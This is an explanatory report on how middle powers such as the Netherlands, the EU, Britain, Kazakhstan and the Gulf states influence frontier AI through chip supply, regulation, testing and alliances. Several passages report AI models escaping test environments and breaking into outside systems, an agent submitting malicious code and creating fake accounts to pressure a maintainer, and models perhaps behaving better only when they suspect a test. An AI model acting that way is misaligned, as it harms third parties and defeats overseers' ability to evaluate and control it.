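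The targets include DUV immersion machines and every factory run by five Chinese companies, among them Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, according to the Office of Senator Ricketts (2026), the bill's lead Senate sponsor. The nationwide ban exempts existing foreign-owned factories in China. This matters a great deal to South Korea, whose memory makers could keep running theirs.

Servicing matters most, because a ban on new sales may come too late. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion. It also predicts that the output of usable chips will fall within 12 to 18 months if ASML stops maintaining the machines. ChinaTalk cites experts who think the machines would all stop working within a year.

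ChinaTalk itself is more doubtful about a servicing ban. ASML and Tokyo Electron mostly employ Chinese engineers in China, and those engineers could go to work for the chipmakers. Spare parts are a bigger problem for the chipmakers. For example, a DUV machine needs a new laser when the old one wears out, and it is unclear whether the bill would stop the laser's makers from supplying one. The Chinese company RSLaser might provide a substitute. Chinese firms can also replace many Japanese machines that etch wafers or deposit thin layers on them, but nobody in China can yet replace ASML's best DUV machines. A servicing ban would probably slow Chinese production gradually. Lithography machines would probably either fail last or, if they failed early, do the most damage.

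ASML and the bill's sponsors draw opposite conclusions from China's wish for independence. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that restrictions make Chinese rivals develop their own tools faster. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, told the newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad* that China would use ASML's machines to build an industry and then push ASML out. Both could be right. China has had ample reason to replace ASML since 2019, so another ban would add little to its motivation, but it would give Chinese toolmakers many customers who could not buy elsewhere.

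### The Dutch refusal

Dutch ministers lobbied against the bill for months. By late June, cabinet members were in Washington over it for the second time in a short period, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). The government's tone hardened in November. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesperson called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners". On 26 November, Trade Minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands would not let others dictate to it and that the bill went "far, far too far", according to ANP's *Kabinet over Match Act* (2026).

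The Dutch government accepts some export controls, but prefers to decide on licences case by case and to agree on restrictions with its allies. It wants to make these decisions itself, even where it might decide much as the United States would.

The money at stake is large, but estimates depend on what is included. China provided 33 per cent of ASML's €32.7 billion revenue in 2025, or almost €11 billion. A newer article, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026), puts the Chinese share at about a fifth, perhaps for a later period. Service revenue from China is usually estimated at $1 billion to $1.5 billion, but up to $9 billion in total Chinese sales could be at risk. Dassen has warned that a full servicing ban could cut ASML's revenue by 14 to 15 per cent, or nearly €5 billion at the 2025 level. His figure is much larger than the service revenue, possibly because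 customers won't buy machines that nobody may repair. ASML could survive such a loss, but it would be a heavy one, caused by another country's policy.

Complying with American chip curbs could also provoke Chinese retaliation. In July Beijing denounced the plan to attach the MATCH Act and two other chip bills to the annual American defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Chinese decrees adopted this year threaten heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to obey foreign sanctions, so ASML might have to break either American or Chinese law. Beijing could also restrict exports of raw materials to Europe, as it has with rare earths.

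Dutch countermeasures against the United States are much vaguer. On the day Sjoerdsma spoke to parliament, The Hague Insider's *Netherlands draws red line over US MATCH Act* (2026) described the government as preparing for a confrontation, but its known moves are visits, letters and appeals. Prime Minister Rob Jetten announced a direct appeal to Congress in early December, and EU Trade Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič insisted that allies should agree on export restrictions together. The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument allows it to retaliate with tariffs or limits on services when another country tries to force it to change policy, but using it would require broad support from governments that depend on American protection. The Netherlands could also delay ASML deliveries to American chip plants, but that would invite American retaliation, and this risk makes threats by small allies hard to believe.

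On 8 December, IO+ reported that the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego thought the MATCH Act too broad and expected it might slip to 2027. That evening, despite the appeals, a senior House Republican released the defence bill with the act in it. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the House could vote that week. Sjoerdsma was due in Washington on 9 and 10 December for talks. *Inside the Dutch lobby against the MATCH Act* (The Hague Insider, 2026) described them as part of a battle increasingly beyond Dutch control.

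Events in the United States moved the bill more than anything in Europe did. Lawmakers became more interested after revelations about Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer. US prosecutors are investigating whether Megaspeed helped smuggle Nvidia products to China, which the company denies. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that Congress was on track to pass the measures within days. A year earlier, Nvidia and the White House got a similar chip bill removed.

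The Dutch may still have won a concession. Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under Biden, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the December text was softer than the original. The December version would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several advanced tools that China can now buy. No public evidence shows whether the Dutch, the Japanese, American companies or senators such as Gallego brought about the change.

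### Whether any supplier has won a demand of its own

American allies have successfully resisted an export control before. In 1982 the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a gas pipeline from the Soviet Union to Western Europe. European governments told their companies to carry on, and Washington withdrew the sanctions a few months later. According to ChinaTalk, the Dutch are in a weaker position because European leaders in 1982 saw the pipeline as vital to their energy security, while the MATCH Act mainly threatens the sales of a few companies. The Netherlands and Japan have also tacitly accepted American authority over chip tools by letting Washington use its rules to stop smuggling in other countries.

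Technology has also made resistance riskier. In 1982, a European company could often finish its part of the pipeline with equipment it already had, but ASML needs a steady supply of American parts. A Dutch order to keep servicing machines in China could endanger ASML's whole business, including its sales to Taiwan and South Korea.

South Korea has won a narrower concession. In 2025 the United States withdrew the standing permission that let Samsung and SK Hynix bring American tools into their Chinese factories. After South Korea objected, it granted approvals for 2026, which kept the factories running, but the companies now have to reapply each year. In January 2026 Taiwan negotiated lower American tariffs in a deal under which its companies promised to invest $250 billion in the United States. Much of that money is for chip factories, which will also make Taiwan easier to replace as a supplier.

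All these governments asked for better treatment of their own companies. None is known to have demanded that an American or Chinese developer slow down, add safeguards or share its models in return for chips or tools. No supplier seems to have tried to influence the direction of frontier AI, so there is no example of such an attempt failing.

The Dutch demand would speed up Chinese AI if it succeeded. Chinese factories would continue to have their machines serviced and could buy more DUV machines, and Huawei could make more chips. The Netherlands might have good legal and commercial reasons for the demand, but a country that sets its own policy on a chokepoint can still speed up the race.

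### Two disputes over supply

Suppliers have rarely applied pressure, and neither of the two best recent examples was about AI. In July 2019 Japan tightened export controls on photoresist, hydrogen fluoride and fluorinated polyimide, which South Korean companies needed to make chips and displays. Japanese firms produced most of the world's supply of these materials. Exporters now needed a separate licence for each contract, which could take about 90 days. Japan cited security concerns, but the move followed South Korean court rulings that ordered Japanese companies to compensate people who had done forced labour during colonial rule.

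South Korea's chip factories kept running because they had some stock, Japan began to approve shipments within weeks, and buyers found other routes, such as photoresist that a Japanese company made in Belgium. The South Korean government paid for domestic production, complained to the World Trade Organization and threatened to end an intelligence-sharing agreement with Japan. South Korean consumers boycotted Japanese goods. Imports of Japanese hydrogen fluoride fell by more than four-fifths between 2018 and 2020, partly because South Korean firms learned to make it. The most advanced photoresists were harder to replace, and Japan kept most of that business.

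Japan lifted the controls in March 2023, after a new South Korean president proposed that a South Korean fund pay the victims. That was close to what Tokyo had wanted, but it took nearly four years and a change of government. The wish to cooperate against North Korea and China probably mattered more than the controls on chemicals.

The second dispute, over the chipmaker Nexperia, ended quickly. Nexperia is based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen, is owned by China's Wingtech, and makes cheap, simple chips that carmakers use by the billion. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government took powers to block decisions at the company, fearing that its Chinese owner would move production and know-how out of Europe. A Dutch court then suspended Nexperia's Chinese chief executive. American pressure played a part here too. Nexperia had just come under a new US rule on subsidiaries of blacklisted companies,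 and American officials had told the Dutch in June that an exemption would probably require a new chief executive.

China responded on 4 October by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, which packaged about 70 per cent of its chips. Within weeks carmakers were running short of chips, and Honda stopped a factory in Mexico. China began to allow exports again after Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of October. On 19 November the Dutch government suspended its order, but the court's suspension of the chief executive remained in place. The company split in practice, with its European side withholding wafers and its Chinese side looking for other suppliers.

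Beijing got the Dutch order suspended in seven weeks, although the chips cost a few cents each and other companies make similar ones. Japan had a stronger hold on the supply of products that are harder to make, yet it waited years for a result. China succeeded faster mainly because its customers ran out sooner. It stopped its exports, whereas Japan only slowed them, and a car factory cannot finish a car that lacks one small part. China could also negotiate directly with Washington, whose rule had helped start the dispute, to settle it. Both suppliers were also harmed, as Japan lost customers for good and Wingtech lost control of much of its company.

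A threat to AI developers would differ from the Nexperia dispute because a data centre can keep using the same chips for years, while a carmaker needs new chips for every car.

### How soon a cut would slow frontier training

A simple model gives a rough estimate of the delay. Suppose an American developer has 100 units of compute and had planned to double it every nine months, the trend that Pilz and colleagues found. Suppose also that installed chips keep working and that nobody can get round the cut. In the first case, TSMC stops making AI chips, but those already in production arrive over the next three months. In the second, ASML stops delivering EUV machines but still services those it has already delivered. The last machines delivered take nine months to come into full use, and their first chips take another three months, so chip output grows as planned for a year and then stays level.

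| Months after the cut | Planned compute | If TSMC stops making AI chips | If ASML stops delivering EUV machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 6 | 159 | 126 | 159 |
| 12 | 252 | 126 | 252 |
| 24 | 635 | 126 | 485 |
| 36 | 1,600 | 126 | 718 |

Losing TSMC would leave the developer with half its planned compute after a year, while a cutoff of new EUV machines would take almost three years to have the same effect. The second delay could be even longer, because better chip designs get more performance from the same number of wafers, and TSMC could shift some capacity from phones to AI.

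A developer that runs short of compute can delay a slowdown in training by diverting compute from its customers. Suppose the developer uses 40 per cent of its compute for training and research and 60 per cent to serve customers. If it raises the research share to 80 per cent, it can keep its research on schedule until month 12, even with no chips from TSMC after month 3. It would then have 25 units left for customers, down from 60 at the start. Few companies would choose that, but one that believed it was a year from superintelligence might, especially with government money.

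If growth in compute accounts for half of progress, as Cotra assumes, a developer whose compute stops growing advances at about half its former pace. Two years after a complete halt at TSMC, the developer would be about six months behind schedule if it had diverted compute from its customers to research, and ten or eleven months behind if it hadn't. The delay would be somewhat longer in practice, since researchers also need compute to test new methods.

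A partial cut would delay the developer much less. If it got two-thirds of its planned deliveries after the third month, it would have 465 units after two years, only four months behind the plan. The effect of a cut in South Korean memory would fall between these cases, because Micron would continue to supply some memory. A complete cut by Japan could eventually be as severe as one by TSMC, but only after chipmakers had used up their stocks of chemicals.

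The effect also depends on which superpower the cut hits. China gets few chips from TSMC legally, so a halt there would mainly slow American developers. A delay of six to eleven months is about as long as China's recent lag, so Taiwan could erase much of the American lead. No Taiwanese government would want that, and the United States would go to great lengths to prevent it. Several suppliers acting together could affect both sides more evenly by halting chip deliveries and banning the servicing of chipmaking machines in China. China would still slow down later than the United States, because its DUV machines might run for a year or more without ASML's support.

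Even a complete halt to chipmaking in January 2027 might not slow a determined developer until January 2028, which would be too late if the AI Futures Project's November forecasts are right. But the developer's owners would come under pressure much earlier, because share prices would fall within hours and companies would soon have to turn customers away. A supplier could win a concession in those months if it could endure the American response for that long.

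## Whether foreign rules and tests change what developers do

A state can influence a frontier developer even if it has no chips or chipmaking tools to withhold. It can set conditions for selling models in its market, as the European Union does, or become so good at testing models that developers want its help, as Britain has. But a developer can meet many rules with paperwork alone, or by changing only the version it sells in one region.

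### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that sells a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains. It is therefore extraterritorial, like the MATCH Act, though a developer can avoid it by staying out of the European market.

All developers of such models have to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The law presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" once its training compute reaches 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a tenth of the Californian threshold. Its developer must then also notify the European Commission, test the model by trying to make it misbehave, reduce the risks found, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The risks include help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation,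 according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

A Code of Practice from July 2025 turns these general duties into procedures. Companies that sign it write a safety framework and send every update to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises frontier developers. They also adopt safeguards, such as filtering training data, teaching a model to refuse certain requests and limiting early access to vetted users (*Global AI Governance Overview*, 2025). Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign still has to show that it obeys the law.

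Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed all three chapters of the code, and xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code restricts innovation, as Kroet (2025) reported. No large Chinese developer is on the list of signatories.

The EU has delayed other parts of the Act. Rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, will now apply from December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2028. As scheduled, the duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026.

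### How the EU has used its powers

The European Commission can now demand information from a developer, test a model itself, order the developer to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It still prefers private "technical compliance dialogue", according to its *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It has held such talks with developers since 2025, but outsiders cannot see what the talks have changed.

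As of 6 December 2026, demanding information was the only formal power the Commission was publicly known to have used on frontier developers. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates the first requests to 24 August. They covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

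The AI Office then had two specific incidents to investigate. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An Anthropic model had also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission also wanted to know how the companies had changed their safety practices since the incidents.

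The Commission's public statements have been tougher than its actions. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in September Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told developers to "get their house in order" and mentioned a possible model recall. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations of the two companies could open in December or January.

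The companies may have a good legal defence, because the Act exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment, which legal experts had questioned in October. A broad exemption would let the EU regulate the models companies sell but not the unreleased ones they use to build the next generation.

The AI Office also has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Chinese business news site Yicai reported that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI break-in from a company blog post. The office is buying outside expertise, including help from METR in assessing the risk of losing control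 of a model.

### Which rules developers follow everywhere

Foreign companies sometimes follow EU rules in all their markets because meeting one standard is cheaper than meeting several, a pattern called the Brussels effect. After the EU passed its data protection law, for example, many companies rebuilt their systems for handling personal data and then had little reason to keep a weaker version for other countries.

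Schwab and colleagues report that writers disagree about whether this will happen with AI. Some expect developers to sell the same model everywhere and simply give European customers more documents. Others point out that the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and that building a different model for each market would be expensive.

Which side is right depends on the rule. Suppose a developer makes a yearly profit of $3 billion in the EU and would lose all of it by leaving.

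| EU rule | Cost of following it worldwide | Cost of following it only in the EU | Cheapest response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove dangerous material from training data | $200 million | $2 billion, for a second model | Follow it worldwide |
| Block certain requests | $500 million | $150 million | Follow it only in the EU |
| Wait six months before release | $10 billion | $1.5 billion | Follow it only in the EU |

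Only the first rule changes the model that the rest of the world uses. The six-month wait would delay Europeans' access to new models without slowing development. If even following a rule only in the EU cost the developer more than $3 billion, it would do better to leave the EU.

Developers have already split their compliance in this way. In January 2026, people were using xAI's chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of real people. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and Britain's media regulator opened an inquiry. The social network X then stopped Grok from editing photographs to show real people in revealing clothes, but it blocked some other image generation only in countries where the images were illegal. The European Commission opened an investigation later that month under a different EU law, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the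 microscope* (2026). Foreign governments probably helped bring about this change in an American developer's safeguards, although California was also investigating.

### What developers have changed

The AI Act's most visible effect is new documents. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found 39 summaries of training data and graded most of them C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. None listed the websites the developer had collected data from. OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) found a similar pattern among smaller developers on Hugging Face, where statements about the Act mostly concern who is responsible for compliance rather than how to achieve it.

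Products have changed too. Since August 2026 the Act has required machine-readable marks in AI-generated content, and more than 180 organisations have signed a separate code on labelling it. Meta is among them, according to the European Commission. OpenAI has extended its marks to audio. These changes are only partly due to the EU, because China has required similar labels since September 2025 and California has passed its own law.

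The EU may also have influenced which dangers developers look for. Several developers added harmful manipulation to their safety frameworks in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Google DeepMind did so in September, two months after the Code named it as a risk that signatories must assess. California's law does not cover manipulation, so the EU's Code in particular could well have prompted the addition. But Google had studied the problem for years and may have planned the addition anyway.

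The Act has had much less visible effect on Chinese developers. AI Accountability Lab found a training-data summary from only one of them, MiniMax. The Act relaxes some duties for open-source models, but not for those with systemic risk, so the largest Chinese open-weight models should be subject to the full rules. But the EU would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no European office, and it cannot recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. If compliance became expensive, the rules would therefore burden American developers more than Chinese ones, and Washington would have another reason to object.

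### Leicht's objection

Leicht expects the EU to back down once its rules burden American developers. He accepts that the Code's safety chapter is an effective way to apply the law, but he doubts that the EU rules add enough to California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, to justify the effort advocates put into them.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Above 10²⁵ operations | Above 10²⁶ operations |
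| Main duty | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Government testing | The AI Office can demand access to a model | No power to demand access |
| Maximum penalty | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, or removal from the market | $1 million per violation |

The European law is much stronger on paper. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue could be fined $1.5 billion, 1,500 times the Californian maximum for one violation. But the EU has not yet fined a frontier developer under these rules, and some of the public evidence suggests that California's law has influenced developers. Anthropic has published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework since December 2025. Its promise to explain important changes within 30 days follows the Californian law almost word for word, according to *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026). Public evidence may understate the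 EU's influence, though, because developers send their framework updates to the EU's AI Office but must publish them under Californian law.

The best reply to Leicht is that the EU can force developers to answer questions they would rather avoid. OpenAI and Anthropic could choose what to tell the public about their escaped models, but they cannot lawfully give the AI Office false or incomplete answers to its formal requests. The EU's rules are also a backup for California's, because President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws, and no American court can strike down the AI Act.

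American companies have also stayed with the Code despite their government's opposition. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that the Trump administration accused the Commission of forcing them to sign it. The companies' staying is only weak evidence against Leicht, who expects companies to tolerate rules that burden them little.

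The expected investigations could provide a much better test of Leicht's prediction about enforcement. If the Commission orders OpenAI to change how it contains models during testing, and OpenAI does so worldwide and keeps the change after Washington protests, Leicht would be wrong. If the Commission instead settles for a few more documents, or drops the case during a trade dispute, his prediction will look right.

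Testing his claim about SB 53 requires comparing companies. If developers that signed the Code adopted safeguards against manipulation and Meta did not, the Code probably made a difference. If Meta adopted them too, commercial pressure or shared research is a more likely cause.

### What Britain's testers can do

Britain's AI Security Institute tests models that companies choose to submit. It cannot demand a model or order a developer to change one. Its staff measure what a model can do, try to get past its safeguards, and study how much it would help someone carry out a dangerous task. Companies cooperate partly because the institute has skilled testers and access to government knowledge about weapons. They also prefer to hear about a weakness before criminals find it.

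This work has led developers to change their safeguards. In September 2025, Anthropic wrote that it had redesigned part of its defences because the institute and its American counterpart had found a general way to disguise harmful requests. OpenAI said the same month that the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, some of which led to fixes. Both companies benefit from looking open to scrutiny, but their accounts describe specific changes and are the clearest evidence that a middle power has made frontier models somewhat safer for users everywhere.

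A more troubling case began with the institute's own cyber tests in July 2026. Across ten test runs, the institute recorded 19 events in which AI agents took unauthorized action against real systems or people. In one of them, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute had given the model internet access and switched off its cyber safeguards. It says no harm resulted.

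In October the institute published further experiments in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. It replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, but the model attacked just as often. This makes it harder to explain the behaviour as a misunderstanding about whether the target was real. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, Anthropic's own study published that month, called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

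A foreign government's test therefore led an American developer to examine a serious fault in its model and publish the results. It is less clear that the test changed how Anthropic trains its models. Newer Claude models attacked less in the replay, but they also said more often that they were being tested. They may have learned better behaviour or may just behave better when they suspect a test.

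Voluntary access limits what the institute can achieve. A company can withhold a model, allow too little time for testing or ignore the results. Schwab and colleagues report that outside evaluators in general complain that their access is inconsistent and often lasts days rather than weeks. The institute can download Chinese open-weight models without permission, but by then copies are in circulation and the developer can't fix them all.

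Other governments can use the institute's findings. A Council of the EU document on cybersecurity cites the institute's research on how quickly the length of tasks AI can complete is growing. Closer cooperation would combine the work of Britain's testers, who are strong but have no legal powers, with the legal powers of the EU, which has only a small testing team. However, developers could stop submitting models to the institute if they came to expect that the weaknesses it found would lead to EU fines.

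### Rules in other middle powers

A developer would find it harder to leave the EU, or to build a special version for it, if many other markets had the same rules. Schwab and colleagues looked for such rules in twenty jurisdictions, including the EU as a whole. They found 101 relevant documents among the laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills published by 30 July 2026. From these they recorded every provision on assessing large-scale risks, testing models, banning dangerous uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. They also recorded where a full search had found nothing, and outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction.

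Sixteen of the twenty address at least three of the subjects, but only 22 per cent of the provisions are in binding law. Most governments thus agree on which subjects to address but leave companies free to decide how to act on them.

- **Testing.** Of 136 provisions, six are binding and two of those apply to the company that built the model. One is in the EU's AI Act and the other in South Korea's AI law. The paper is inconsistent here, because its abstract says that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes such a duty. South Korea's maximum fine is in any case only 30 million won, or about $20,000.
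- **Bans.** The researchers found 127 prohibitions. Ninety concern how people use AI, 24 concern what a model is able to do, and 13 concern harmful results. None sets a level of ability at which a ban takes effect, and 56 per cent do not specify how anyone would detect a violation.
- **Incident reports.** Only 27 provisions require or recommend reports of serious incidents. Outside the EU, no developer has a binding duty to make them.

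The study measures what is written down, so it cannot show whether companies comply. Its categories also come partly from the AI Act, which helps the EU score well, but the gap between the EU and everyone else is too large for this to explain much of it.

Other governments have been slow to copy the European model. Bills in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria would place binding duties on developers, but none has passed. Chile's government based its bill closely on the EU's AI Act, and universities, businesses and civil society groups all opposed the bill at public hearings. Two Chilean experts said the administration that took office in March 2026 had not supported it either. For now, the EU is the only large foreign market with strict rules for a frontier developer's models, apart from China, where the leading American companies don't offer their services.

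### Effects on direction and pace

Foreign rules and tests have had a modest effect on the direction of frontier AI. Britain's institute has helped strengthen safeguards in models that people use around the world. The EU has made developers disclose more and has probably added to the pressure to label AI-generated content and test for manipulation, but it has not publicly forced any developer to train a model differently. Nearly all the developers that changed their practices are American.

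There is no good evidence that foreign rules and tests affect the pace of development. The Code could slow it, since signatories promise not to proceed with a model whose risks are unacceptable. But each company sets its own criteria for what is acceptable, and companies often loosen their rules. Zhu traced 710 commitments through successive versions of developers' safety frameworks, relying heavily on AI to classify them, and found that 75 per cent of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. The AI Office would have to reject a company's criteria, and then defend that decision against Washington, before the promise could slow any developer.

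Groups of world leaders have called for mandatory testing, which could restrain developers more strongly if governments also agreed on what tests a model had to pass. Voluntary testing may instead speed up releases slightly, because expert help with safeguards can let a developer release a powerful model sooner.

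## Whether states courted by both sides gain influence

A country without chip factories or skilled model testers may still have something both superpowers want, such as cheap electricity, minerals, money or a large population. In 2026 the United States and China each formed a group of countries around AI. Many governments could now choose between the two, and perhaps get them to bid against each other.

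### What the two groups offer

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to reduce AI supply chains' dependence on China. China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) followed in July 2026, when 29 countries signed its founding treaty, according to Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026).

| | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
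| Leader | United States | China |
| Members | 26 signatories by October 2026, including Japan, India, the UAE and Kazakhstan | 29 founders, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan |
| Legal form | Non-binding declaration | Treaty that creates an organisation in Shanghai |
| What members agree to | Coordinate on supply chains and help protect sensitive technology | Cooperate on the development and governance of AI |
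| What they hope to get | American chips and models, factories and investment | Cheaper Chinese technology and a voice in AI standards |

Neither group formally requires much of its members. In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, the signatories say they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology. This leaves Washington free to decide which partners it trusts and how hard to try. The declaration contains no deadlines, penalties or sums of money.

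On 15 November 2026, ten members signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration. They promised to protect sensitive technologies and the infrastructure AI depends on, such as ports and power supplies, and to set up five working groups (Maxwell, *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest*, 2026). The declaration imposes no immediate trade restrictions (Radar Digital, *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*, 2026).

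Washington has put little public money behind the group. In March it announced plans to allocate $250 million to a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) could not establish how much of this Congress had approved or the department had spent. The full sum would be less than $10 million per signatory. When Paraguay joined in October, offering minerals and hydroelectric power, the announcement named no companies, projects or investments, according to Prokerala's *Paraguay joins US-led AI infrastructure pact* (2026). Members must therefore hope mainly for private investment.

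Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, calls it a "two-way street" between Washington and its members, according to Prokerala's *AI security* (2026). But in a talk at the Hudson Institute, he presented it as part of a plan to win the AI race and make American-led systems the "global default". Members may be able to influence which mines or ports get built, but neither declaration gives them a say in how American developers train their models.

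WAICO is more explicitly about governing AI. Its founding agreement aims to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping presented WAICO as an answer to the Global South, and that UN Secretary-General António Guterres said at the launch that every nation needed a seat at the table. WAICO could influence the direction of AI if it set standards that Chinese developers had to follow, but its published aims include no such requirement.

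### Kazakhstan in both groups

Kazakhstan has tested how far a country can go in dealing with both sides. Its AI minister went to Washington in June 2026 to join Pax Silica, and three weeks later went to Shanghai to sign the WAICO agreement. The country has minerals that AI hardware needs, cheap electricity, and room for data centres, which have become unpopular in the United States. Fortune's *As the US and China divide the world into AI blocs* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes what each side has brought.

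From the American side, Kazakhstan got an investment deal involving Nvidia, worth up to $10 billion, for a "data center valley". At the prices in Leicht's plan for a joint frontier project, the full amount would pay for about 200 megawatts of chips and buildings. This is a lot for a country of 21 million people, but less than 4 per cent of the capacity Leicht thinks one major American developer has scheduled.

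Chinese companies invested a record $2.8 billion in Kazakhstan in 2025, according to local officials. This investment can't be a reward for joining WAICO, because it was made before WAICO existed and was spread across the whole economy. In July Xi met Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, to discuss further cooperation on infrastructure.

Kazakhstan doesn't seem to have given up anything to belong to both groups, though it may have to later. When Washington launched Pax Silica, the State Department said it was "not about isolating others", according to LatestLY. By October 2026 the department was saying that a country could not be a trusted partner while substantively engaging in initiatives with "a competing vision for super intelligence". It did not explain what counts as substantive. A country might be able to send a minister to a ceremony in Shanghai but not to adopt Chinese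 technical standards.

Kazakhstan was not among the ten countries that signed in San Francisco, but neither were most other Pax Silica members, so its absence is only weak evidence that Washington has begun to exclude it. Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat, told the Associated Press that the country was in a "very precarious spot".

By the three-question test, Kazakhstan has gained investment and probably better access to chips, which is a good deal at least for now, but it has gained little influence over AI itself. No American or Chinese developer is known to have changed a model or its safeguards for Kazakhstan's sake.

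Hosting can also cause more problems for a country than its government expects. The Philippines agreed to provide land for a Pax Silica industrial hub the size of about 3,000 football fields. Maxwell reports that more than 70 organisations have joined a campaign against the hub because it could use up to 90 million litres of water a day and displace hundreds of Indigenous Ayta people. A Philippine official said that the United States had asked for US law to apply in the zone and for diplomatic immunity for American staff, and that the Philippines had refused. Helberg denied seeking immunity. If the official's account is right, the Philippines changed an American plan, but the change concerned who governs the land, not AI models.

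### The Gulf states

The United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Qatar have more to bargain with than Kazakhstan. They have cheap energy, large state investment funds and governments that can approve data centre sites quickly. In May 2025, the week Trump toured the region, his administration scrapped a Biden-era rule that would have capped exports of AI chips to most countries.

During that visit, the UAE and the United States announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi that could eventually draw five gigawatts. OpenAI and its partners planned to use one gigawatt of it and to open the first 200 megawatts in 2026. Under a preliminary agreement, the UAE could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. About a fifth would go to the Emirati company G42 and the rest to American companies operating in the country.

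Washington attached demanding conditions. The UAE promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those it builds at home, and to bring its security rules closer to American ones. G42 had removed Huawei equipment and sold its Chinese investments before Microsoft became a partner in 2024. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided they met strict security and reporting rules. That was far fewer than in the preliminary agreement, although American companies in the Gulf could get their own licences.

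The region still uses Chinese AI despite these conditions. In September 2026 Humain unveiled a platform built on a Chinese company's open model, although Saudi Arabia also has a deal with Nvidia, according to AsiaOne's *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (2026), a fuller version of the Associated Press report. Washington seems to care more about who has access to the chips than about what software runs on them.

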